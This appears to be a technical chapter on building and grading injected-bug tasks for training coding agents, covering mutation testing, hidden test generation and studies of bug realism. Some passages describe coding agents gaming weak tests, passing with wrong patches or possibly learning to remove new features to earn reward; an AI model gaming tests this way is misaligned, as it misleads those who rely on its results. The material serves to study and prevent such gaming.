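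## Measuring and strengthening the tests around a bug

Extra tests cost money, so a pipeline first needs to identify which bugs have weak tests around them, usually by measuring coverage and the mutation score. Gaps are easy to fill in bug-injection tasks because running the original program on a new input gives the expected output.

### Coverage

*Line coverage* is the share of a program's lines that run at least once during the tests. *Branch coverage* is the share of the program's decision outcomes that occur at least once during the tests. An `if`, for example, has two outcomes, true and false.

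The body of pages() is a single line with no branches, so the test `pages(10, 5) = 2` alone gives it full coverage. That test passes on the injected bug `n // size`. The eleven-item test detects the bug without changing the coverage, but the wrong repair `n // size + n % size` passes both tests.

In functions with branches, a wrong repair can also pass tests that reach full coverage. The test that expects k on page 3 runs three of the four lines in the body of page_items(). A second test for page 4 would run the remaining line, `return []`, and bring both line and branch coverage to 100%. The repair that deletes the whole check would pass both tests, although it gives the wrong result for page −1.

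High coverage is weak evidence that tests are good, but low coverage does reveal a gap, because no test can detect a mistake in a line it never runs. In *Probe to Generate*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that in 211 weakly tested SWE-bench Verified tasks, the tests ran on average only 40.8% of the lines in the code that the developer's fix had changed. An injected bug always has some coverage, since it must make at least one test fail, but if it spans several functions, the tests may cover only one of them.

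### Mutation scores

A *mutant* is a copy of a program with one small change. A test *kills* a mutant if the mutant fails it, and a mutant that passes every test *survives*. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

Nine mutants of the last line of pages(), `(n + size - 1) // size`, each make one change. Six replace an operator, turning plus into minus or times, minus into plus or times, and division into multiplication or remainder. Two change the 1 to 0 or 2, and the ninth swaps `n` and `size` in the sum. The two tests kill the first eight, for a score of 8/9, or 89%. The ninth is an equivalent mutant, which no test could kill, and leaving it out raises the score to 100%. The incorrect formula `n // size + n % size` still passes both tests.

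The usual defence of mutation scores is the *coupling hypothesis*, the assumption that tests which catch simple faults also catch most complex ones. The wrong formula above is an exception, but the hypothesis allows exceptions, so the question is how common they are.

Li and colleagues altered the developer's fix in each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks in two ways. One applied 32 fixed rules, with ten attempts per rule at randomly chosen places. The other showed GPT-5-mini the fix and its tests and asked ten times for a slightly wrong version that would probably still pass. At least one rule-made mutant passed the tests in 50 tasks, and at least one model-written mutant passed in 380. Of the 450 tasks in which no rule-made mutant passed, 335 (74%) had a model-written mutant that did. This counts against the hypothesis, but not heavily, because the model was asked for changes that the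 tests would miss, so its mutants are a poor sample of complex faults in general.

Li and colleagues wrote new tests to catch the mutants that had survived the existing tests, then ran the new tests on patches from ten coding agents. Tests inspired by rule-made survivors rejected about 40 patches that had previously passed, and tests inspired by model-written survivors rejected 317. Both come to roughly 0.8 patches per task with that kind of survivor, so rule-made mutants were just as useful when they survived, but they rarely did. The agents had written their patches without reference to the mutants, so a test aimed at one small change often caught a larger, unrelated mistake.

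### Why some equivalent mutants escape detection

No program can correctly determine, for every mutant, whether it is equivalent to the original. Given any program Q, one function could return 0, and another could run Q, ignore the result and then return 0. The two are equivalent exactly when Q finishes. A detector that was always right could therefore determine whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

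Imperfect detectors of equivalent mutants are still useful. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a testing system that used Llama 3.1 70B to judge whether each mutant would always do the same thing as the original. Of the mutants the model called equivalent, 79% were, but it found only 47% of all the equivalent ones. Simple preprocessing of the code raised these figures to 95% and 96%. About a quarter of the mutants were trivially the same as the original and so easy to remove.

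An equivalent mutant that isn't recognized as one lowers the mutation score even though the tests are not at fault. It does less harm when the aim is to produce tests. No test can pass on the original and fail on an equivalent program, so trying to write one wastes a model call.

### Counting survivors around one bug

A mutation score for a whole repository averages over hundreds of functions, most of them irrelevant to a given task. For an injected bug, the pipeline has a record of which functions the bug changed and has their original code, which is a correct repair. It can mutate only those functions and run T on each mutant. Any mutant that passes T but behaves differently from the original code is a wrong repair that the grader would reward, so a list of the surviving mutants is more useful than a percentage.

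Li and colleagues did this for mined tasks and found at least one surviving mutant in 385 of the 500 (77%). Some survivors may be equivalent mutants that their filters missed. More than half of the survivors of each kind changed a condition, so a pipeline that can run only a few mutants could start with those that change conditions.

They also examined 77 of the affected tasks to see why the tests had failed to kill the mutants. In 43, the tests tried too few inputs, as with pages(). In 15, they skipped a path that the fix had also changed, such as a default used when the user supplies nothing. In 13, they ran the right code but checked too little of the result. For example, one Django test converted each page of results to a plain list before checking it, so it could not detect a version that returned plain lists instead of Page objects. In the other six, the tests did not cover surrounding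 conditions, such as a password already stored in the system's settings.

### What a discarded candidate means

A candidate bug that breaks no test, called a surviving mutant, is either harmless or a real fault that the tests missed. The 14,063 requested bugs that Yang and colleagues discarded could therefore be used to look for gaps in the tests without generating new bugs.

Running the candidate and the original on many new inputs can separate the two cases. If any output differs, the change is a real bug, and that input paired with the original's output is the missing test. After adding the test, the pipeline can keep the candidate as a task.

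If the outputs never differ, the change is probably harmless, but the evidence depends on the inputs. After N random inputs without a difference, one can say with 95% confidence that the programs differ on less than about 3/N of the inputs drawn that way, or 1% for 300 inputs. The rejected candidate `(n + 4) // size` always matches the original when `size` is fixed at 5, but when n ranges from 0 to 19 and `size` from 1 to 10, it matches on 104 of the 200 pairs, so five random pairs would miss the difference only 3.8% of the time.

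An input to pages() is two numbers, but in a large project it may be a set of objects in a particular state, reached by calling several functions in the right order. *WitnessGym* measures how well agents can build such inputs. The agent gets the bug's location and a description of its type, but not the test that originally exposed it, and must write a working test that exposes the bug. *WitnessGym* contains 1,300 injected bugs of ten types in six Java projects and cost about $16,500 to build, or $12.70 per bug.

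The best of six agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, succeeded on 68.9% of a sample of 900 bugs, with up to three attempts of 30 minutes each. The weakest succeeded on 18.2%. Giving agents a list of the functions that the original test had run raised success by only 2 to 5 percentage points. The number of functions the test had run mattered more. For inverted conditions, one type of bug, Codex succeeded on 80% of cases when that number was at most 40 and on 52% when it was more than 120. These runs cost at most about 81 cents each on average. Newer models may do better, but an agent's failure to expose a candidate remains weak evidence that the candidate is harmless, especially deep inside a program.

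### Running the original on new inputs

*Differential testing* runs two programs on the same inputs and compares their outputs, so nobody has to work out the right answers in advance. Yu and colleagues used it in UTBoost to compare agents' patches with the developers' patches.

In a bug-injection task, the original program is the standard by definition and can supply an expected output for any input its functions accept. The reference in a mined task is a developer's patch, which may be only one of several acceptable solutions to the issue.

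The pipeline also needs some *rival repairs*, meaning different versions of the code that all pass the existing tests. They can come from earlier solver attempts, surviving mutants or discarded candidates. The procedure is short:

```python
def new_tests(original, rivals, make_input, tries=1000):
    keep, review = [], []
    for _ in range(tries):
        x = make_input()
        outputs = {run(original, x) for _ in range(10)}
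        if len(outputs) > 1:
            continue                    # the original is unstable here
        expected = outputs.pop()
        answers = {run(r, x) for r in rivals}
        if len(answers) > 1:
            keep.append((x, expected))  # the rivals disagree
        elif answers != {expected}:
            review.append((x, expected))
    return keep, review
```

`run` starts a fresh process and returns the output as text, or the type of error if the call fails. It needs a fresh process because Python changes its hash seed only when a process starts, so ten calls within one process could all return items in the same unstable order. The second list, `review`, collects inputs on which the rivals agree with each other but not with the original, either because they share a mistake or because the original does something odd. A model can write `make_input`, or the pipeline can record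 the arguments the function receives during the baseline run and vary them.

Suppose three alternative repairs of `pages()` have passed the existing tests, and the generator sets `size` to 5 and draws `n` from 0 to 19. The third repair returns the same result as the original program, except that it never returns less than one page.

| n | Original | `-(-n // size)` | `n // size + n % size` | At least one page |
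|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 14 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

`n // size + n % size` differs from the original on 12 of the 20 values, and the last rival differs only at n = 0. The procedure therefore keeps 13 inputs, although any one of the 12 is enough to reject `n // size + n % size`.

If nobody has yet seen the wrong formula, the pipeline has to choose test inputs without knowing which ones will expose the error. The formula matches the original on 8 of the 20 values, so it passes three random inputs with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%, and five with probability 0.4⁵, or 1.0%.

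The new tests should stay hidden from the solver, which could otherwise special-case them. The grading script can add them after the solver stops, when it restores the original test files.

### When the original's behaviour is an accident

Always returning at least one page is a reasonable repair for a website that shows a page even when the list is empty. This repair differs from the original function at one input value in 20, and a batch of 20 random inputs has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of including that value. The pipeline draws the hidden tests once for each task, so if they include that value, every attempt that ends in this repair fails.

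| Random inputs | `n // size + n % size` survives | "At least one page" is rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4% | 14% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 40% |
| 20 | almost never | 64% |

After the first five inputs, adding more does little except reject the reasonable repair. Random sampling also understates how often tests would reject it, because people and models who write tests tend to try zero first.

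The broken program offers a clue, which mined tasks lack, about whether the programmer intended the original to return 0 for an empty list. The buggy `n // size` also returns 0 in this case, so the solver could see this behavior, and the issue text did not report it as a problem. A strict maintainer might object to a repair that makes an unrequested change to this result.

With a page size of −5 and ten items, the original returns −1, while the correct repair `-(-n // size)` and the broken program both return −2. Nobody intended any of these results, and nothing the solver can read or run would lead it to −1, so a hidden test of this input would be unfair. If the bug changed the output for an input, the expected value has to follow from the issue text, the documentation or the remaining code. If the output stayed the same, the solver can find the expected value by running the broken program.

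In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply a related rule to the mined tasks of SWE-Gym. They count a passing patch as wrong only if some script gives the same output before and after the developer's fix and a different output with the patch. This rule is a careful way to detect damage to working behaviour, but it misses incomplete repairs. On pages(), contrary to what most people would want, it would reject the repair that returns at least one page and accept `n // size + n % size`, because that formula agrees with the original wherever the broken program does.

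One remedy is to keep a new test only if the documentation, an existing test or another part of the program requires the result. The docstring for pages(), "Return the number of pages needed for n items", suggests 0 for an empty list but doesn't require it. The function page_items() doesn't require it either, because it returns an empty list either way. This rule discards some good tests, because much intended behaviour is undocumented.

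A person or a second model can also review the inputs on which the rivals disagree. If the pipeline groups these inputs by which rival they rule out, the reviewer needs to make only two decisions for the 13 in the example, one about an empty list and one about a partly full last page.

The third remedy is *property-based testing*, which checks that a general statement holds on many generated inputs, without needing one exact output. If p is the number of pages, the pages must hold all the items, so p × size ≥ n. If the list is not empty, the last page must not be empty either, so (p − 1) × size < n. For any n above 0, only one whole number satisfies both statements, so the wrong formula fails at the same 12 values. For n = 0, both 0 and 1 pass. *InfraDev* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks in AI infrastructure, uses both approaches. Some of its hidden tests compare a result with an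 existing implementation, and others check a property, for example that processing data in chunks of a different size leaves the output unchanged. *InfraDev* also runs every test on a "hollow" patch, which contains all the right function names but raises an error whenever a new function runs, and discards any test that this patch passes.

Properties take more thought to write than input-output pairs, and a weak one misses mistakes. The second property above doesn't cover empty lists, so a function that returned seven pages for an empty list would satisfy both properties.

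Another safeguard catches only some unfair tests. Li and colleagues rewrite the developer's fix in ways that preserve its behaviour, such as renaming variables or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, and drop any new test that fails on a rewritten version. Together with a model's review of the remaining tests, this removed 302 of 1,316 tests. The rewriting finds tests that depend on names or code structure but not tests of accidental behaviour, because every rewritten version of pages() still returns 0 for an empty list. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) points to a better check. It evaluates a set of tests by running them on several correct and several incorrect patches for the same issue, and a correct patch that works differently from the reference can expose an unfair test. For an injected bug, strong models could write these patches, and a reviewer could approve them before they are used.

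### Systems that add tests to existing tasks

Several research teams have added tests to SWE-bench Verified and regraded agents' patches with them. For each version of the code that passes the existing tests, Li and colleagues ask a model to write a test that fails on that version, passes on the developer's fix, and calls only the program's public functions. This produced 1,014 tests for 211 tasks. The tests raised line coverage of the changed code from 40.8% to 51.6%, and the scores of the ten leading agents fell by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points. Two of the researchers read 66 of the 329 rejected patches and judged all the rejections correct except one, which was ambiguous. Two repeat runs gave similar results.

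*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared coverage and mutation as guides to writing tests. GPT-5 first wrote extra tests from the issue and the developer's fix. These rejected at least one previously passing patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for lines that no test had run raised the number to 198. Adding tests against plausible wrong patches, which the model wrote to pass the existing tests, raised it to 251. Most of the gain came from asking for more tests, and the tests against wrong patches added far more of the rest than the tests for unexecuted lines.

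The whole process cost $4.98 for each strengthened task, or about $2.50 for each task examined. UTBoost cost less per task examined, but it strengthened only 10 tasks in the same comparison, at $80 each.

The new tests in SWE-ABS rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches (19.8%), though some of those patches may have been correct. The researchers inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 tasks with tests tied to details of the developer's fix. They revised or removed those tests before computing the main result. They call 53 in 500 a false-fail rate of 10.6%, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is the share of tasks with faulty tests, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. Leaving out the 53 tasks reduces the rejections to 1,683, or 15.2% of all the patches, so almost a quarter of the 2,184 rejections came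 from tasks where the first version of the tests was unfair.

Both teams graded five of the same agents. The tests from Li and colleagues lowered those agents' scores by 6.0 to 8.0 points, and the tests from Yu, Cao and colleagues lowered them by 12.0 to 16.6 points. Li and colleagues used a smaller model and kept only tests that killed a survivor, so their tests may miss many wrong patches. The tests from Yu, Cao and colleagues may reject some correct patches. The published results don't show how much of the difference each possibility explains.

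Models are unreliable judges of their own tests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), a model judged whether a new test would block a known wrong patch. Running the tests contradicted the model in 30 of the 61 cases that a run could settle. Only one of the seven weak tasks that the model reported as repaired actually was. Checking a new test takes just two runs, one on the reference and one on the wrong patch, so it is worth doing every time.

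ACH, Foster and colleagues' system at Meta, strengthens the tests of working products. It starts with a written description of a concern, in this case past privacy faults. A model writes mutants with similar faults, and the system keeps those that compile and pass the existing tests. A second prompt screens out equivalent mutants, and a third writes a test that fails on the mutant and passes on the original. In late 2024 the system processed 10,795 Android classes. It kept 9,095 mutants, classified 4,660 of them as real changes in behaviour, and produced 571 tests.

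Of those tests, 277 added no line coverage, so a system that accepted tests only for extra coverage would have discarded almost half. In two trial sessions, Meta's engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed and judged 36% relevant to privacy. The yield is low, at about one test for every eight mutants, but engineers responsible for the code thought most of the tests they reviewed were worth keeping, which the benchmark studies did not measure.

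Showing the model the injected bugs that the tests missed and letting it try again also helps. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reports mutation scores of 89.5% and 89.1% on two collections of small Java functions after several such rounds. In *Knowledge-Guided Synthetic Bug Feedback for LLM-Based Unit Test Generation* (2026), the final tests detected 983 of 1,201 injected bugs, or 82%, even though the system had used injected bugs as feedback while writing the tests. Some injected bugs will probably remain undetected when a pipeline's budget runs out.

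### Whether stronger tests train better models

Two training experiments from 2026, both with mined tasks, reach different answers. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an agent write plausible wrong patches and run the tests on them. In 5,351 of 17,861 tasks, a wrong patch earned the full reward. They strengthened the tests for 4,909 of these tasks, requiring that the developer's fix still pass and that every new check follow from the issue or from established public behaviour.

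They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model twice on the same 4,889 tasks, once with the old tests and once with the new ones. The model trained with the new tests was ahead at every checkpoint. After 200 updates it solved 59.1% of a subset of SWE-bench Verified, while the other model reached no more than 55.5% in 350 updates. By update 250, the model trained with the new tests had solved 29.0% of its training tasks on all eight attempts, compared with 40.9% for the model trained with the old tests. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to false passes under the old tests. Most of their comparisons rest on a single run, so chance could account for some of the gap.

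Zhang and colleagues turned scripts that had exposed wrong patches into 493 new tests, covering 143 of 512 training tasks. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model with and without these tests, using three runs for each condition. With the new tests, the model's rewards on those tasks fell by about 13 points. But the repairs of the model trained without them lost about as much when the researchers regraded them with the new tests, so adding the tests to training had barely changed the model's behaviour. Its score changed by −0.1 points on one benchmark and +1.1 on another, well within the variation between runs.

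The experiments differ in ways that could explain this. Liu and colleagues strengthened the tests for every task in the comparison, and all of those tasks had weak tests to begin with. The tests from Zhang and colleagues covered 28% of the tasks and caught only a quarter of the wrong repairs in a sample. Both groups also measured success with benchmarks whose tests let wrong repairs pass, so a model that had learned to write fewer wrong repairs might show no improvement.

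Zhang and colleagues did raise scores, by 2.4 and 2.7 points on the two benchmarks, when they replaced or repaired tasks whose tests rejected correct fixes. They kept the size and difficulty of the training set about equal. In their setting, these false fails did more measurable harm than the false passes they managed to remove. For injected bugs, that favours a handful of reviewed inputs over a large random batch whose expected outputs are copied from the original program.

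## Judging whether injected bugs resemble real ones

Good grading ensures that a solver really repairs the bugs it practises on. It does not ensure that the practice helps with bugs that people make by accident. Researchers describe injected bugs as realistic or unrealistic, and the word can mean four different things:

- Form: the edit looks like a mistake a developer would make.
- Location: the bug sits in code where real bugs turn up.
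- Difficulty: finding and fixing it takes about as much work as a real bug does.
- Transfer: a solver that trains on it gets better at repairing real bugs.

Shortening pages() to `n // size` is a realistic mistake, since programmers often forget to round up, but its location is less realistic. Nobody has a reason to edit a one-line function that has worked for years, and functions that nobody edits seldom acquire new bugs. Deleting the line `start = (page - 1) * size` from page_items() has the opposite problem. The project's real bugs may occur in that function, but this one makes it crash on every valid page, so a developer would notice before committing the change.

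For training, injected bugs only need to teach a model skills that transfer to real bugs. The other three criteria are ways to predict transfer without a training run, and each can mislead. A benchmark has to meet a stricter standard, because its score should predict how often a model repairs real bugs. Yang and colleagues say that using their tasks for evaluation would first require a thorough study of how faithful they are to real issues.

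### Mutants and real faults in software testing

Software testers faced this question decades earlier. They compare testing methods by the faults each one catches, and because real faults are scarce, they often use mutants (programs with injected faults) instead. Daran and Thévenod-Fosse first compared mutants with real faults in 1996, using 12 real faults in a program of about 1,000 lines. According to *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018), they found that the two produced quite similar errors and failures.

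Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) studied 38 faults in about 6,000 lines of code. They concluded that mutants made by rule resembled real faults, but that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. A fault-detection method tested on hand-planted faults would therefore look less effective than it is. Researchers who train coding agents now tend to complain instead that deliberately planted bugs are too easy.

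The largest of these early studies, *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just et al., 2014), used 357 real faults from five programs totalling 321,000 lines. A test suite that runs more of a program catches more mutants and more real faults, so the two rates would rise together even if mutants were nothing like real faults. The study controlled for coverage and still found a statistically significant correlation between the two rates.

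Later work looked at individual faults. Testers call a mutant *coupled* to a real fault when the tests that catch the mutant also catch the fault. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) cites studies in which about 27% of real faults were coupled to none of the commonly used mutants. It also cites a comparison of their code, in which real faults typically involved more code than mutants and were rarely equivalent to one.

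*How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* (2023) compared mutants with real faults on a stricter scale, based on how many tests fail and why. Of 32,002 mutants, 9.92% were strongly coupled to one of 144 real faults, and about half of the faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant. Rule-based mutants can therefore resemble many real faults, but most resembled none of those in the study, though some may resemble faults that nobody recorded.

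A correlation across whole test suites is enough to justify a mutation score, because the score averages over many mutants. For training tasks, the realism of each bug matters, because each task contains a single bug and the solver learns from it whether or not the average is good. Most of the evidence also comes from ordinary programs. According to *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025), nobody had previously made a systematic comparison of mutants with real faults in deep-learning software, where randomness can make a test catch a mutant in one run and miss it in the next.

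### Comparing behaviour instead of text

Two bugs can look different and do the same damage. Testers measure this with the *Ochiai coefficient*, which compares the sets of tests that two faulty programs fail. If A and B are those sets,

similarity = |A ∩ B| / √(|A| × |B|).

The value is 1 if both programs fail exactly the same tests and 0 if they have no failing test in common. Suppose the real bug was `n // size`, which fails the eleven-item test of pages() and the test that expects k. Three injected bugs compare with it as follows:

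| Injected bug | Tests it fails | Similarity to the real bug |
|---|---|---|
| `round(n / size)` in pages() | Eleven items, k | 1 |
| `>=` in page_items() | k | 0.71 |
| `n // size + 1` in pages() | Ten items | 0 |

The last bug is the most similar to the real one in its text but the least similar in its effects. However, the measure misses differences that the tests don't cover. With eight items at five per page, `round(n / size)` correctly gives 2 and `n // size` gives 1, but no test uses eight items, so the two bugs look identical.

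*IBIR* (2020) describes an injector that imitates a real fault using its bug report. With 100 injected faults per target, the most similar one scored above 0.5 for more than half of the targets. Ordinary mutation scored significantly lower with the same number of attempts. Many of the injected faults still had low similarity, so the best-of-100 result overstates how similar the faults would be in a pipeline that kept all of them.

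Security flaws are harder to compare this way. *Vulnerability Mimicking Mutants* (2023) counts a mutant as mimicking a vulnerability only if the similarity is exactly 1. The comparison requires a test that exposes the vulnerability. If only one test does, a mutant that fails it and three others scores 0.5. CyberForge plants flaws that must pass every existing test, so the sets of failing tests are empty and the formula divides by zero. Comparing such a flaw with a real one requires first adding the inputs that trigger each of them to the test suite.

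### What SWE-smith's training comparison can show

Yang and colleagues measured transfer directly, using the same method as in their comparison of issue texts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 1,000 bugs of each of four kinds. For each kind, they trained a separate student model on 507 of the successful runs, then tested it on SWE-bench Verified.

| Kind of bug | Successful runs by Claude | Real bugs the student solved |
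|---|---|---|
| Requested from a model | 802 | 5.7% (±1.5) |
| Rule-based edit | 745 | 8.6% (±1.8) |
| Function rewritten by a model | 507 | 8.8% (±1.7) |
| Undone pull request | 557 | 9.2% (±1.7) |

Undone pull requests come first and bugs made on purpose come last, which fits the idea that realism helps. But the top three scores are within 0.6 points of each other, or three tasks out of 500, which is too close to rank them. Rule-based edits are the least natural in form, yet the student trained on them did about as well as the one trained on undone pull requests.

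The low score for requested bugs is more interesting but not conclusive. It is 3.5 points, or about 17 tasks, below the score for undone pull requests. If the published errors are standard errors, the standard error of the difference is √(1.5² + 1.7²), or 2.3 points, and a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in eight.

A student model that solves fewer than one real bug in ten mostly solves the easiest ones, so its score is weak evidence of what helps with harder bugs or larger models. Comparing equal numbers of runs also hides differences in yield, as it did for issue texts. Requested bugs gave 58% more successful runs than rewritten functions, and nobody tested whether the extra runs would make up for the requested bugs' lower value.

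Yang and colleagues still used the comparison to shape the final training set, collecting more runs on rewritten functions and undone pull requests because those had done best. Requested bugs make up more than a third of the SWE-smith tasks but only 11 of the 5,016 runs used to train the 32-billion-parameter model, so that model's 40.2% score is almost no evidence of how useful they are.

Difficulty did not predict training value either. Yang and colleagues scored easy, medium and hard tasks as 1, 5 and 9 and built four training sets of 500 successful runs, with average scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8. The student models trained on these sets solved 12.4%, 10.8%, 13.6% and 12.2% of SWE-bench Verified, respectively.

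This may mean that difficulty does not matter, but the experiment has weaknesses that could hide an effect. The model that rated the tasks' difficulty was right 68% of the time, compared with about 54% for always answering "medium". The training sets also contain only runs that passed, so the hard tasks in them were probably either the easiest of the hard tasks or ones that an incorrect solution passed.

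Other results from the same work suggest that the choice of repositories matters too. Yang and colleagues trained students on 700 runs over rule-based bugs from 4, 25, 50 or 100 repositories. Students did better with more repositories, though the gain shrank as the number grew. They also trained models on 700 runs over rule-based bugs in SymPy and tested them on 22 later SymPy issues. The 32-billion-parameter model rose from 33.3% to 42.4%, with a slight loss on other projects. That gain is only two issues, but a 7-billion-parameter model trained on SymPy bugs also scored 21.2%, compared with 13.6% for one trained on many repositories. Training on crude edits to a project seems to teach a model something useful about that project.

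A looser comparison is between models trained on injected bugs and models trained on mined ones. A student trained on 500 successful SWE-smith runs solved 28.2% of SWE-bench Verified, while SWE-Gym's model, trained on 491 runs over real bugs, solved 20.6%. The two models used different agent software, so the gap does not show that injected bugs are better, but it does make it hard to argue that they are much worse.

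### Bugs that appear while an agent adds a feature

Many real bugs arise when somebody changes working code for another reason. *BugPilot*, by researchers mostly at Microsoft, imitates this with a method called FeatAdd. They ran a coding agent with Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-smith's 128 ready-made environments, several times per repository. The agent's instructions are to look through the code, choose a suitable new feature and build it without breaking anything, making at least two related changes in different files. The pipeline then runs the existing tests. If one fails, the whole change becomes an injected bug, and a model writes a bug report from the test output.

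In the example repository, an agent might add an option to count only full pages:

```python
def pages(n, size, whole_only=False):
    full = n // size
    return full if whole_only else full + 1
```

The option works, but ordinary calls now return 3 pages for ten items, and an existing test fails.

The word "accidental" may not fit all of these bugs. According to the caption of the paper's pipeline diagram, the researchers ask the model to keep changing the code until the tests fail. The main text and the *BugPilot* blog post describe only a single check at the end. If the caption is right, some of the bugs come from repeated requests for more changes, which is not how most features get written.

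For comparison, the researchers told the same agent to plant bugs deliberately, a method they call BugInstruct. SWE-bench Verified provides the real bugs in this table:

| | Real bugs | SWE-smith | Planted by the agent | Caused by a new feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average patch length, in tokens | 394 | 598 | 435 | 4,376 |
| Average files changed | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Average net lines changed | 5.6 | −3.2 | 12.4 | 415.9 |
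| Solved by Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.9% | 65.9% | 54.6% | 41.4% |

In size and difficulty, feature bugs resemble real bugs least, while SWE-smith bugs are close to real ones. Feature bugs look somewhat larger than they are, because about half of the files are new, half of the lines are documentation, and a solver need only correct the faulty part. Still, the average feature bug involves 206.5 lines of code, compared with 8.8 for SWE-smith, and the solver has to find the fault in that code. *BugPilot* describes feature bugs as the hardest for all three models tested, but GPT-4o solved 18.5% of them and only 13.4% of the planted bugs.

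The researchers base their claim of realism on the types of bug. They had a model sort the bugs from all the collections into ten types, such as wrong conditions, mismatched function signatures and stale stored data. SWE-smith's bugs were mostly wrong conditions, whereas feature bugs were spread more evenly, much like real ones. Most of the planted bugs fell into two types, stale shared data and accidental changes to a caller's data. This is probably largely because the prompt suggests five kinds of bug, nearly all about shared or unexpectedly changed data. The experiment therefore compares feature bugs with bugs from one narrow prompt, not with planted bugs in general.

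To test transfer, the researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,621 successful runs by Claude Sonnet 4, on tasks from SWE-smith and from R2E-Gym, a collection made by undoing developers' commits. They then gave copies of this model about 1,200 more runs from one source each and tested each copy three times on SWE-bench Verified:

| Source of the extra runs | Average score | Solved in all three tests |
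|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 37.0% |
| R2E-Gym | 50.7% | 36.6% |
| SWE-smith | 50.5% | 36.6% |
| Planted by the agent | 49.9% | 33.0% |
| Caused by a new feature | 51.9% | 39.4% |

The model trained on feature bugs scored highest, but its margins are small. It solved 64.4% of the tasks at least once in three tests and 39.4% every time, so its results on about a quarter of the tasks varied from test to test. With that much variation, a three-test average has a standard error of about 0.7 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 1.1. The 2.1-point lead over no extra training is about twice that error, while the leads of 1.2 points over R2E-Gym and 1.4 over SWE-smith only slightly exceed it. This estimate leaves out chance differences between training runs of the same model.

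With a 14-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning on feature bugs lowered the score from 41.1% to 40.4%. Reinforcement learning on them did better, reaching 42.2% with the smaller model and 52.4% with the larger one after 25 updates. The *BugPilot* post reports no significant gain from reinforcement learning on the other bugs. Feature bugs should help most on the 40 SWE-bench Verified tasks that span several files. The fine-tuned model solved 1.7% of these, compared with 2.5% after training on extra SWE-smith bugs, but a difference of one success in 120 attempts is too small to show benefit or harm.

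### When the broken test was right to break

A new feature may make an existing test out of date. At least two of the nine example bugs in the *BugPilot* paper appear to be of this kind. In one, an agent added a source of technology-related data to Faker, a library that generates fake data. An existing test failed because it compares the library's list of sources with a fixed list. The bug report describes the new source as "unexpected". A developer would have added its name to the test, but the solver's changes to tests don't count, so it has to remove or hide the feature.

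The other example comes from Pygments, which colours source code for display. A change had improved the contrast of a colour scheme, and the test failed with a message containing congratulations and the name of a script that updates the stored values. The bug report itself says that better contrast should be welcome. If grading restores the stored values, the only way to pass is to make the contrast worse. The paper lists this example under accidental changes to a caller's data, which casts some doubt on the automatic sorting into types.

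Accidental bugs have a related problem. The tests in T existed before the feature, so none of them check it. In the example above, a solver could earn the reward either by correcting the rounding or by deleting the `whole_only` option. By the last update of the reinforcement learning run, the solver was passing more than 50% of its attempts at feature bugs, compared with 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. This may be because it became better at debugging or because it learned to remove new features.

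A pipeline can reduce both problems by keeping the agent's description of the feature. A second model can then judge whether each failing test could pass with the feature in place, and the pipeline can discard the candidate if any could not. The pipeline can also add a few tests for the feature that pass on the broken program, and require the repair to keep passing them. The researchers also warn that agents will break fewer tests as they improve, so the method may run short of bugs. They suggest having a weaker model write the features.

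### Learning to make bugs from old fixes

*SWE-at-Scale* aims for realistic bugs by training a model on real fixes in reverse. The researchers began with more than 134,000 fixed issues from four public collections and removed every repository that appears in SWE-bench Verified. They discarded fixes that changed only comments, imports or formatting, checked that each patch applied cleanly in both directions, and balanced the rest across bug types, repositories and file lengths. They then trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the remaining 13,407 reversed fixes, using a single graphics card. The model reads a whole source file, chooses where to put the bug, and writes a patch that introduces it.

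In a variant called SWE-at-Scale+, the trained model describes the change in words, and another model carries it out as an ordinary request, without being told that the result is meant to be a bug. Both versions check the bug and write its issue text much as SWE-smith does.

Every method started from the files behind the SWE-bench Verified tasks and had up to five attempts per task. SWE-at-Scale+ produced a usable bug for 94.0% of the tasks and the direct version for 72.6%. Rewriting functions, the best SWE-smith method here, reached 72.2%. Adding features succeeded far less often. It probably yielded only a few dozen tasks, because its solve rates with the four solvers (58.62%, 37.93% and 62.07% twice) are all multiples of 1/29. It also used 2.29 million tokens per task, about 130 times as many as the direct version.

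To measure form, three software engineers saw an injected bug beside the real one from the same code and chose the one they would be more likely to meet at work. They chose the injected bug 55.9% of the time for the direct version, 61.2% for SWE-at-Scale+, and at most 51.8% for rewritten functions. A perfect imitation would score 50%, because the engineers could only guess. At 61.2%, they often found the injected bug more believable than the real one, perhaps because real bugs can be odd and a model writes tidy reports. The test measures how plausible a bug seems, not how common it is.

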